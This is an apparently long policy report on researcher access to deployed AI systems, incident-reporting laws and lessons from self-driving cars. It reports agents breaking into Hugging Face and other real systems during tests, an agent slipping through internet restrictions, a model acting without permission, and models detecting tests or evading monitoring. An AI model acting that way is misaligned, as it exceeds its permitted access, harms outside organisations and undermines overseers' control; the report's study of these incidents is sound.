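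OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for these tests to measure what the models could do. According to a section heading in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, safeguards used in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. In that respect, the test was more dangerous than a release would have been. The safety of a laboratory test depends on how well it is isolated. Uber's test car killed a pedestrian before Uber had a product to sell, and OpenAI's models harmed another company before the model mainly responsible was available outside OpenAI. Neither the pedestrian nor the company had agreed to take part in the tests.

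Outsiders could investigate only on OpenAI's terms. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two employees of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period included the main part of the attack but not the warning signs in May and June, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of those signs.

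Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that the company's Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations, during tests. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed test environments that another company had set up incorrectly. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access.

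The usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use. In these cases, the models had been told that they were in a test, but their targets were real. If they believed what they were told, they had less reason to hold back, although the instructions alone can't show whether that is why they went ahead.

Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reports that Anthropic found the break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Tarre reports that they occurred in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If another company had run only 5,000 equally risky tests, it would have had about a one in five chance of seeing at least one similar incident. Even complete records of how the public uses Claude would not have revealed these break-ins, because they happened during testing.

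## Who can see deployed systems, and which questions need that access

Anthropic could find its models' break-ins because it kept a record of every test run. Outsiders who want to study how a chatbot affects the public have no comparable record. They can use the product, read what the company publishes, collect conversations from volunteers, or rely on laws that require companies to report.

### What researchers publish

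Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, argue that too little research examines AI systems once they are in use. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers kept only papers containing words such as "safety", "bias" and "benchmarking", about half the total, then used a language model to select those about safety or reliability. This left 1,178 papers, 795 from universities and 383 from companies.

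A language model also sorted the 1,178 papers into eight categories, using their titles and abstracts. The companies concentrated on alignment (making a model behave as people intend) and on testing and evaluation. Most of that work concerns models before release. Universities did more of the work on ethics and bias. The companies' choice of topics also matters to other researchers, who cited the companies' generative AI papers 78 times on average, compared with 22 for the universities' papers.

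Strauss and colleagues then searched for high-stakes subjects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. They found them in 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones. These are shares of all the generative AI papers, not just the 1,178 about safety. Many of the others try to make models faster or more capable, so they have little reason to discuss subjects like medicine or fraud. Strauss and colleagues also give the proportion of papers on each subject that counted as safety research. Multiplying the number of papers on each subject by that proportion gives a total of about 114, or roughly one in six of the safety papers.

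The method has other weaknesses. The keyword search identifies a paper's subject but doesn't show whether anyone studied a system in use. A paper on forecasting share prices could count under finance, while a study of people who depend emotionally on a chatbot would count only if its title or abstract contained a word such as "addictive". Each safety paper could belong to only one category, so several papers on sycophancy ended up under alignment. One table also gives 1,527 corporate papers and another gives 1,272, and using the lower total would raise the corporate share from 4% to 5%. The sample contains only published work and ends in March 2025, so it misses later studies such as OpenAI's replays of real conversations.

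Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers access to data from deployed systems. But the companies already have that data and still published a smaller share of papers on these subjects than the universities did, so lack of access can't explain the companies' neglect. Strauss and colleagues attribute much of it to incentives, since a company has little to gain from publishing evidence that its product harms people. Lack of access may well limit university research, but counting papers can't show how many studies researchers gave up on.

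### Access to the model

Researchers do give up on studies for this reason, according to Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. They interviewed 12 AI researchers, seven of whom, mainly based at universities, said that access helped to decide which projects they pursued. Bucknall and Trager also examined 66 safety papers and divided access to a model into five forms:

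| Form of access | What the researcher can do | Research that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send prompts automatically and collect the replies, sometimes with the probability of each word | Most tests of what a model can do and how it behaves |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further | Work on alignment and on resistance to attack |
| Inspecting | See the numbers inside the model as it processes a prompt | Interpretability, which tries to explain how a model works |
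| Modifying | Change those numbers and see how the output changes | Interpretability |
| Background information | Learn about the training data and design, or compare related models of different sizes | Explaining why a model behaves as it does |

Industry researchers studied models that their own organisations had built in 26 of 37 papers. Academics did so in one of 18, and usually used models that anyone could download. In 2023 those models were often too weak to show the behaviour the academics wanted to study. More capable models can be downloaded now, so this may be less of an obstacle.

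Sampling can show what a model does but often not why. One researcher published an explanation of a model's behaviour that depended on the model having been trained on human feedback, and later learned that it hadn't been. Several interviewees wanted companies to say exactly which model they were offering. Bucknall and Trager recommend that companies keep old versions available so that others can repeat experiments.

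None of the taxonomy's five forms of access includes data on a model's use, such as conversation logs, the number of users or any record of what happened to them. A researcher with all five could study a model in detail and still not know how many people it had harmed, just as someone with a complete copy of Waymo's software couldn't calculate the cars' crash rate without crash reports and mileage.

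### Permission to test

Anyone with an account can send prompts to a chatbot, but a researcher who tries to make it misbehave may be breaking the company's rules. In 2024, researchers writing on the website of Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others often prohibited research into their models' weaknesses. Companies could sue researchers or suspend their accounts, often with no formal way to appeal. A speaker in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk about the researchers' proposal, said that researchers without connections to the leading companies also worried about their chances of getting a job there.

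Car testers have more secure access than chatbot testers. Someone who buys a Tesla and films it failing a track test still owns the car, whereas a chatbot company can end a tester's research by closing their account.

Companies run access programmes, and OpenAI offers some researchers cheaper use of its models. But the companies decide who gets in, and according to the Knight post, some programmes don't reply to applicants. A company can also limit what outsiders examine, as OpenAI did when it asked outside investigators to look at only one week of the Hugging Face attack.

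The researchers therefore proposed two promises that companies could make voluntarily. Under a legal safe harbour, a company wouldn't sue people who test its models in good faith, and under a technical safe harbour, it wouldn't suspend their accounts. In return, testers would obey the law, protect users' privacy and report flaws responsibly. Because a researcher and a criminal may type the same prompts, the researchers also suggested that companies review some testers in advance, with help from independent bodies, and hear appeals from those they have wrongly suspended.

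Progress has been slow. OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its protection to academic research on model safety. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection. In January 2026, the security company HackerOne launched a standard safe harbour for AI testing (HackerOne, 2026). It binds only the organisations that adopt it. They agree to treat good-faith research as authorised and not to take legal action, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*.

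Even a perfect safe harbour would protect only researchers' use of a system. It would help them find out whether a chatbot can give dangerous instructions, but not how many people have received them.

### Donated conversations and incident databases

Researchers can ask users to donate their conversations instead of getting them from the company. EU data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their personal data, and ChatGPT users anywhere can export their chat history.

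Donated data have an advantage over a company's logs because researchers can ask donors what they did after a conversation. But donors decide whether to take part, and people are probably least willing to share the conversations that matter most for research on harm. Donations also become outdated quickly. OpenAI's forecasts of its new models' behavior were less accurate when it used the older WildChat conversations instead of its own recent ones. The lawyers in the Benavides case relied on something similar to a donation, a copy of the data from the crashed car's computer, which was enough to explain one crash.

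Public databases of AI incidents, which Strauss and colleagues call piecemeal, collect cases mainly from the news. They can show that a kind of failure has happened and help testers decide what to look for. They can't be used to estimate how often failures happen, because they don't record how much people used each system, and the number of entries depends partly on what journalists find interesting.

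### Laws that give researchers data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers the most direct legal right to data. It requires very large online platforms and search engines (more than 45 million monthly users in the EU) to give approved researchers data for studying risks to society, such as harm to elections or mental health. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply for data that isn't public. Lawmakers wrote the act with social media in mind, and a chatbot company has to comply with this requirement only if the European Commission has designated its service as a very large platform or search engine.

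Under the other laws, information goes mostly to governments. The EU's AI Act requires companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. It will later require makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, usually within 15 days. Serious incidents include harm to health, property or fundamental rights. Researchers don't automatically get access to these reports.

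California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 calculations. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Large developers must also send the office summaries of how they assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, normally every three months.

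The main weakness of California's AI safety law is its definition of an incident. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and that a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the attack didn't meet the threshold. A near miss may therefore go unreported, although near misses are often the best warning of something worse. The federal order on crashes has a lower threshold for robotaxis, whose operators must report many crashes in which nobody was hurt.

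Outsiders will also see little of what companies report. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records act, according to an unofficial copy of the law on Counsel Stack. The emergency services office will publish anonymised summaries each year, starting in 2027, so at the end of 2026 the law had produced no public data from which anyone could calculate a rate. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies and says California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. OpenAI has also asked the state to strengthen the law, according to Chen (2026), *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

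New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no results yet. It covers the same class of models but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. That period starts when a company determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The public will also be able to report suspected incidents. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems independently. If developers cooperate, the centre could produce evidence that doesn't depend on their reports.

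Both state laws focus on disasters. New York's RAISE Act defines a catastrophic risk as one involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Loneliness, flattery and bad medical advice would rarely qualify, however many people they affected in total. A business doesn't come under the Act just by buying an ordinary AI application, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, so a clinic whose chatbot misled patients normally wouldn't have to report it under the Act.

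### What California's investigators learned

A government can learn more by investigating. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, accusing the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking a state law against unfair competition. His complaint says that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators about more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

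No court has tested these allegations, and the figure doesn't mean that OpenAI's agents carried out 80 successful attacks. But if the count is right, anyone who relied on the company's public statements would have known about only a third of the incidents. Calculating a rate would also require the number of test runs, which is missing.

According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out. The dispute shows that what outsiders can learn depends on what a company chooses to call an incident and which incidents it makes public. In September, Forlini (2026) reported a separate complaint in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says that OpenAI promised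 to publish some of its risk assessments, including on loss of control, and didn't do so.

### The case against wider access

Privacy is the strongest objection to sharing conversation logs. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and these details may still identify them after their names are removed. Bucknall and Trager describe a proposal that avoids sharing the logs. Researchers write their analysis using fake data, and the company's systems then run it on the real data. The researchers get totals without reading anyone's conversations, but they have to trust that the company has supplied complete records.

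Companies also want to protect trade secrets. A competitor can cheaply imitate a model by training on its answers, and even knowing a model's size can encourage others to build one as large. These risks justify care with a model's internals and large samples of its output, but they are a poor reason to withhold the number of users or people harmed. Waymo publishes its crashes and mileage, and its business has still grown quickly. Tesla had the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes redacted as confidential, but a rival would learn little about how to build a car from a description of one reversing into a post.

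Security is a more serious concern for the most capable models. A detailed account of how a model escaped from a test could help an attacker, and nobody can withdraw a dangerous capability once it has spread. SB 53 requires officials to weigh such risks before passing reports on. Bucknall and Trager suggest giving deeper access only to researchers who have earned more trust, with an independent board deciding who needs what. They acknowledge that fair criteria would be hard to set. A board that favoured people with established reputations would exclude some of the researchers who already struggle to get access.

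Liability can also discourage companies from collecting evidence at all, because victims can sue using the same logs that help researchers measure harm. Strauss and colleagues call secrecy an economically rational response to this risk and to competition. They point to American banks, which have to report suspicious transactions but can't be sued for reporting in good faith. A similar rule for AI could protect companies from being sued for reporting harm while leaving them liable for the harm itself. If the rule also kept the evidence out of court, people such as Naibel Benavides Leon's family could lose their best chance of compensation.

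Strauss and colleagues propose a scheme that combines these protections. Academics with verified identities could see limited samples of a system's records, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. The scheme would address most of the objections if someone independent decided who qualified. It would be less useful for studying rare harms, since a small sample might not contain any.

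### Matching the question to the access

How much access a researcher needs depends on the question. The table below is this report's own analysis and doesn't come from the works cited. "Least access" means the smallest amount that can give a convincing answer, though more access often gives a quicker or better one.

| Question | Least access that can answer it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Can a failure occur? | Use of the system | An engineer at Consumer Reports got a Tesla to drive on Autopilot with nobody in the driver's seat |
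| How often does it harm people? | Records of harm and of exposure, both from ordinary use | The insurance institute could calculate a crash rate for Waymo but not for Cruise or Zoox, which hadn't published suitable mileage |
| What caused it? | For one event, the system's own record of it; for a pattern, a system whose conditions the researcher can vary | The record of a Waymo's exchange with its remote assistant explained why the car passed a school bus in Austin |
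| How do people change their behaviour? | A working system and volunteers whom the researcher can follow for weeks or months | Drivers who borrowed a Volvo for a month paid less attention as they got used to its lane-centring |
| Could an unreleased system do grave harm? | The system itself before release, in an isolated environment and with its safeguards reduced | OpenAI tested how well its unreleased models could break into computer systems |

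A single failure answers the question in the first row by proving that a system can fail, but no number of successes can rule failure out, especially if a model detects that it is being tested.

Only the question about rates always requires records from ordinary use, and for chatbots even the company may not have them. The company knows how many conversations took place, but possibly only a hospital, an employer or a family knows that somebody was harmed. Researchers could instead survey randomly chosen users, which would work for common harms. For a harm that affected one user in 1,000, however, they would need about 96,000 replies to estimate the rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence. They would also have to work out how many of the harmed users would have been harmed without the chatbot.

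Finding a cause may require more or less access than finding a rate, depending on the cause. With only accounts and volunteers, researchers can randomly assign people to different chatbots and learn whether one gives worse results. Learning which part of that chatbot's training was responsible requires training versions with and without that part, which usually only the developer can do.

Studies of behaviour depend more on time than on access. Volunteers can use a product that anyone can buy, and researchers can question them without the company's help. But the company may change the product during the study, so it helps if the company agrees to keep one version running until the end.

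Access to deployed systems can't answer the last question, because the system isn't in use yet. An outside tester needs the developer's permission, enough time before the release date, and a version without the safeguards that would hide what the model can do. The test environment also has to be secure, as Hugging Face's experience showed. California and New York will receive summaries of the companies' own assessments of how they use such models internally. A regulator who doubts one of those summaries will still need an independent test of the model.

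## What carries over from cars to other AI systems

Regulators and researchers have about ten years' experience with cars that do some of their own driving, much more than they have with chatbots and agents. Interconnects' *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI* uses these cars to illustrate problems common to every AI product that ordinary people use on a large scale.

The early debate about self-driving cars also shows the risk of drawing lessons too quickly. Lee (2024), in *What the AI safety movement can learn from the self-driving industry*, recalls a 2016 survey that asked whether a car should swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcycle, given that its passenger was more likely to survive than the rider. The crashes that killed Joshua Brown and Elaine Herzberg involved no such dilemma. Brown's car didn't brake for a trailer, and Uber's software didn't account for people crossing outside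 a crosswalk. Lee argues that a productive debate about safety has to be specific.

### Five lessons from a road-safety adviser

Missy Cummings, an engineer who specialises in systems that people and machines operate together, became NHTSA's senior safety adviser in late 2021. Her 2023 article in IEEE Spectrum, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, drew five lessons for AI in general. She argued that driving software and language models both work by using statistics to guess what should come next, whether a word or a movement of the steering wheel.

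Cummings's first lesson is that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer. Supporters of self-driving cars often cited an NHTSA figure that drivers cause 94% of crashes, but NHTSA had described the driver's error only as the last event in a chain of causes. Cummings listed four crashes from 2021 to 2023 that she blamed on software, and said that testing, mostly in the real world, was the key to reducing such errors. Waymo's school bus recall is a later example of a software error. But a list of crashes doesn't show how often they happen, and Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes suggests that its programmers' mistakes do much less harm than the drivers' mistakes they replaced, though that result applies only to Waymo.

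Cummings also argued that AI fails in ways that are hard to predict. She cited phantom braking and said self-driving cars had about twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers. That is no longer true of Waymo. The IIHS found that its cars were hit from behind 40% less often per mile than human drivers. Her general point has held up better, since OpenAI's long-running model failed in ways the company's tests hadn't covered when staff began using it. However, testers can find some unexpected failures in advance, as they did when a simulator exposed Autoware's fault at a roundabout.

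The third lesson, that statistical estimates are no substitute for judgement, is based partly on a Cruise crash in June 2022. The car began a left turn across traffic, then braked in the middle of the intersection because its software predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn. The Prius was going too fast to turn, and it hit the Cruise car, injuring people in both. Cummings wrote that language models likewise "simply cannot cope with a lack of information" and can't assess whether their estimates are good enough.

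Later progress has weakened this claim more than any of the others. OpenAI says its long-running models can solve difficult, open-ended problems, which usually require working with incomplete information. The break-in at Hugging Face, which nobody at OpenAI wanted, supports the company's description. It also undercuts Cummings's remark that a language model may give you nonsense while a car can kill you, because language models now take actions as well as produce text.

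A narrower version of the lesson still applies, which is that models are poor at judging when to stop and ask. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quoting the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. It also sometimes turned to outside tools that might have been unsafe.

Cummings's fourth lesson is that companies have to maintain AI as well as build it. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. Its software had estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected a correct laser measurement. Cummings concluded that a language model can't learn about something new until it appears often enough in the training data. Chatbots can now search the web, so this no longer limits what they can tell a user, though the model itself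 changes only when its developer retrains it. Maintenance has also proved to be a risk, since updates introduced both the Waymo school bus fault and GPT-4o's flattery.

Finally, Cummings urged regulators to consider the whole system. She described a driver stuck among 20 Cruise cars that had lost their wireless connection. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, describes a Waymo that couldn't change lanes because another Waymo was in the way and didn't yield. This lesson applies well to AI agents. Testing one agent alone could not have revealed that OpenAI's agents would use a shared message board, as they did in the Hugging Face case.

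### Cars as a small version of the AI safety problem

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist sceptical of warnings about AI catastrophe, listed fully self-driving cars among his "canaries", or signs that human-level AI was getting close. He expected that people would have plenty of time to design off switches after such a sign appeared. Englander (2020), in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, summarised the argument and added that he thought anyone who put fully self-driving cars into practical use would first have had to solve "more limited versions of AI safety". He left open whether the solutions would work for much more capable systems.

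One reader of *New article from Oren Etzioni* objected that a car's goals are clear, and that failing to recognise something in the snow has little to do with giving an AI system the right values. Another replied that there will always be unrecognised objects, so the hard part is deciding what to do about them. The two disagreed about the Uber crash in the same way. The investigators' findings support the second reader's view, since Uber's software had detected Herzberg but kept changing its classification of her. That reader also accepted that cars need engineering that still works in unusual situations rather than the advanced ideas that alignment researchers discuss.

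Waymo has since shown that engineers can do this well enough for its cars to crash far less often than human drivers. But it did so partly by limiting where the cars drive and giving them remote staff to consult. Those measures wouldn't help anyone set the goals of a system more intelligent than its makers. Etzioni's point about off switches has a similar gap. Another reader noted that an off switch is trivial to design for a system that isn't trying to avoid it, but quite hard to design for one intelligent enough to know about the switch and remove it.

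Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, started a related argument with a forum post called *Existential AI safety is not separate from near-term applications*. He was replying to Paul Christiano, who worried that people annoyed by overcautious chatbots might turn against alignment research. Casper agreed but argued that work on present-day systems also helps prevent catastrophe. To make self-driving cars safe, for example, engineers have to get better at building reliable systems and detecting anomalies, and he found it hard to imagine that none of this would be useful later. He also thought safety researchers had made unnecessary enemies by dismissing such work.

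Christiano answered that his own research on detecting anomalies would look very odd if judged by its usefulness for cars. He was mainly worried about two failures. An AI system might understand the world so differently from people that it reports what a person would say instead of what is true. Or it might realise it is being evaluated and behave differently once it believes it is free to act. He considered the first very unlikely to be serious in cars, because engineers can check what the software reports against the actual road. He thought someone who wanted to make cars safer should find out which failures matter most and work on those.

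Casper replied that any misaligned model will do something bad in some set of situations, so a tool that finds deeply hidden faults should find ordinary ones too. Another commenter suggested a counterexample, a tool for detecting whether a model is truthfully reporting what it knows, since a car that drives badly isn't concealing an ability to drive well. Casper pointed out that the technique behind that tool could also be used to look for other things. They eventually agreed that research that improves the technique in general could help with both kinds of system, while research that refines it for truthfulness may help only with models that have some notion of truth.

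Later evidence supports each of them on a different point. Methods for measuring rare failures seem to carry over. OpenAI's researchers have suggested oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, as car researchers do with dangerous traffic. But commercial models can now often detect when they are being tested, which was Christiano's second worry, and car research has no method for this. Christiano had allowed that deliberate attempts to make a system fail might help with both problems, and that is roughly what has happened.

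### How quickly the technology spreads

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject the idea that AI is like a separate species. They compare it to electricity and the internet, "normal" technologies that still transformed society. According to Jotwell, a website where academics review legal scholarship, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the rise of a technology into invention, innovation (turning the invention into a useful tool) and diffusion (its spread through society). They regard most progress in generative AI so far as invention.

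Self-driving cars have spread slowly. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, yet by early 2026 robotaxis had driven only about one mile for every 16,500 that Americans drive in a year. If other AI spreads as slowly, researchers will have time to study its harms in use, and companies will have time to respond. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan adds that evaluating a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful. The medical advice trial found the same for safety, because models that did well alone did much worse when people used them.

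The pattern is less reassuring for chatbots and agents. A robotaxi company has to buy cars and enter one city at a time, but ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users within two and a half years of its launch. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens objects that a technology can differ from earlier ones even if its effects arrive gradually. Slow diffusion also doesn't protect against harm during development. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in had no public users.

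### Operating limits for a general-purpose model

Engineers use an operational design domain to determine which conditions to test, and the operator uses it to determine where the car may drive. In IEEE Spectrum, Cummings called on regulators to do something similar for AI in general by defining "reasonable operating boundaries" and issuing permits based on them.

Those boundaries are hard to define for a general-purpose model. A car company can specify a maximum speed or exclude snow, and sensors can usually detect when the car has reached the limit. A chatbot accepts any text, and a question about chest pain may come up halfway through a conversation about homework. The developer can forbid certain subjects, but users can disguise what they are asking for. Testers also can't judge how difficult a request is from its subject, as they can judge a driving situation from speed and visibility.

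Companies can set limits more easily for a particular product. A clinic could restrict its chatbot to booking appointments, then test it on the requests patients make. Companies can also limit the files, websites and tools an agent can reach. OpenAI now believes developers should train their most capable models without live internet access. It has cut its training systems off from the internet and has teams of its strongest models try to get out.

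Limits only work if somebody enforces them. Tesla told drivers where to use Autopilot, but the car let Brown use it elsewhere. Agents are harder to contain than cars because they may find ways around a limit while pursuing a task. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents used a gap in its internet restrictions to consult a public chatbot. Testers therefore have to check whether an agent stays within its limits as well as how it behaves inside them.

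### Safety cases for training

A safety case has to show that a system is safe enough "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). A robotaxi's operational design domain provides that context. If nobody can say what a general-purpose model will be used for, it isn't clear what its safety case has to show.

OpenAI has proposed applying the idea before there is a finished product. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any reinforcement learning on its most capable models. This avoids some of the problem of context, because the developer controls the training conditions.

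According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines don't cover the use of models, even inside the company. They recommend that developers:

- avoid rewarding models for cheating, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter
- use partly trained versions of a model to attack the barriers meant to contain it
- track how often models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further work
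- prevent automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide things from the people monitoring it

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would each be able to veto a training run. Those in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

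OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Waymo's task is easier because a new version of its software drives mostly the same streets as the last one, and crash records can later show whether its safety case was wrong. A safety case for training has to cover abilities that the model may not have yet. The managers with vetoes would also all work for the company training the model. Waymo likewise judges its own readiness, but outsiders can check its judgment against public crash reports.

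In November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that its requirements were slowing releases. It mentioned holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it had made that decision by about the time it published the proposal. So the decision shows that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a release, not that safety cases work. The blogger at thezvi wasn't sure the proposal would be enough, but thought carrying it out fully would be a huge improvement.

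### Learning from other companies' accidents

*A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) argues that self-driving car companies should have to learn from one another's failures, as airlines do. After an Air France flight crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, agencies spent two years searching for the fuselage and found that ice had disabled the speed sensors, the autopilot had disengaged, and the pilots had mistakenly held the plane in a stall. Airlines around the world then had to train their pilots to handle high-altitude stalls, Airbus replaced the sensors on two of its models, and other manufacturers tested theirs in icy conditions.

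Bauranov, a former aviation safety researcher, says robotaxi companies keep repeating accidents. Eight months after the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, a Waymo hit a metal barrier while turning. The barrier caught on the car, which kept pushing it while heading for the side of the road and scraped five parked vehicles. In both cases the car moved after a collision when it should have stopped.

He wants NHTSA to have a power like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can describe an unsafe condition and require every operator to show that it has dealt with the problem in its own fleet. The rule would specify the dangerous behaviour but not how to write the software. Companies would also report near misses, using a common set of categories. Since 1976 pilots have been able to report theirs confidentially to a NASA system, without fear of punishment.

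Bauranov's history can't show how much of aviation's improvement came from shared learning. Fatal accidents fell from 10 per 100 million miles in the 1930s to 0.1 in the 1970s, but aircraft and navigation also improved greatly over that time. Bauranov also says that Waymo provides more than 95% of American robotaxi rides. If so, making companies learn from one another would help only modestly at first, because most of the accidents Waymo's passengers might face would come from Waymo's own faults.

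Shared learning may therefore be more valuable in AI, where several large developers run similar systems. By the end of July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by their models during tests, and Anthropic disclosed another in September, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website in the spring, and company officials did not disclose this for weeks after they learned about it. A directive of the kind Bauranov proposes could have required every developer to check whether its test environments were isolated.

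Companies have begun to share some of this voluntarily. Under a process that OpenAI announced in 2026, any employee can flag an incident. The company discloses straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. This process differs from the pilots' scheme in that OpenAI itself decides which reports to publish. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

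The number of AI incidents is a practical obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. By Bauranov's count, the NTSB has investigated about 153,000 aviation accidents since 1967. Most of the AI incidents are probably far less serious than aviation accidents, but someone still has to decide which ones to investigate fully.

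A deeper problem is that someone usually has to be hurt first. In 2016 the NTSB's chairman, Christopher Hart, said in a speech that the board was already working with the industry "rather than waiting for accidents to happen". *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that he didn't know Brown had died seven weeks earlier. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in 2026 and wrote that learning by trial and error "guarantees periodic failures". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that he wants AI companies to resemble nuclear plants and busy airports, with layers of protection against human error. But aviation developed many of its protections after crashes, which makes airports an awkward model for ending trial and error. AI companies could still copy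 those protections without repeating the accidents, but only for failures the two industries share.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Some differences between cars and general-purpose AI strengthen the case for studying deployed systems, but the size of the possible harm weakens it. A car crash rarely kills more than a few people, whereas a highly capable model might do damage that society couldn't recover from, so the record of self-driving cars is a poor argument for releasing such a model to learn about it. This objection doesn't apply to harms like loneliness or bad advice, which are individually small and hard to see without studying many users.

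Exposure is also harder to count. One mile on a city street is roughly comparable to another, but one conversation may be a request for a recipe and another a suicidal person's only contact that day. A single agent task may involve one action or thousands. Outsiders therefore need more detail from companies than the total number of conversations, which makes access to usage data more important than it is for cars. This variety also makes any single rate calculated from that data less informative.

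Researchers can compare the safety of self-driving cars with that of human drivers, though even this comparison can be weak. Bauranov says that Waymo's two fatalities in 200 million miles are a somewhat better rate than the human one of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, but the 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 3.6, so the human rate is well inside it. A chatbot has no obvious human equivalent, because it might replace a doctor, a search engine, a friend or nothing at all. This is a reason to favour controlled research, in which researchers can create a comparison by randomly assigning people to the chatbot or an alternative.

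An average can also hide unusual faults. Schneier, Sanders and colleagues argue in *3 Ways to Keep AI on Our Side* (2025) that AI makes "weird" mistakes that safeguards designed for human error may not catch. A system could do better than people overall and still fail in situations that any person would handle easily. Bauranov rejects "fewer crashes than human drivers" as a sufficient standard for the same reason.

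Driving is a narrow task, which is why Liu and colleagues could write an exam with only 14 skills. Nobody could write a complete list of skills for a model that people use for medicine, law, programming and companionship. This difference makes access more valuable, because testers need to observe real use to learn what to test. It matters much less for a product with one purpose, such as the clinic's booking system.

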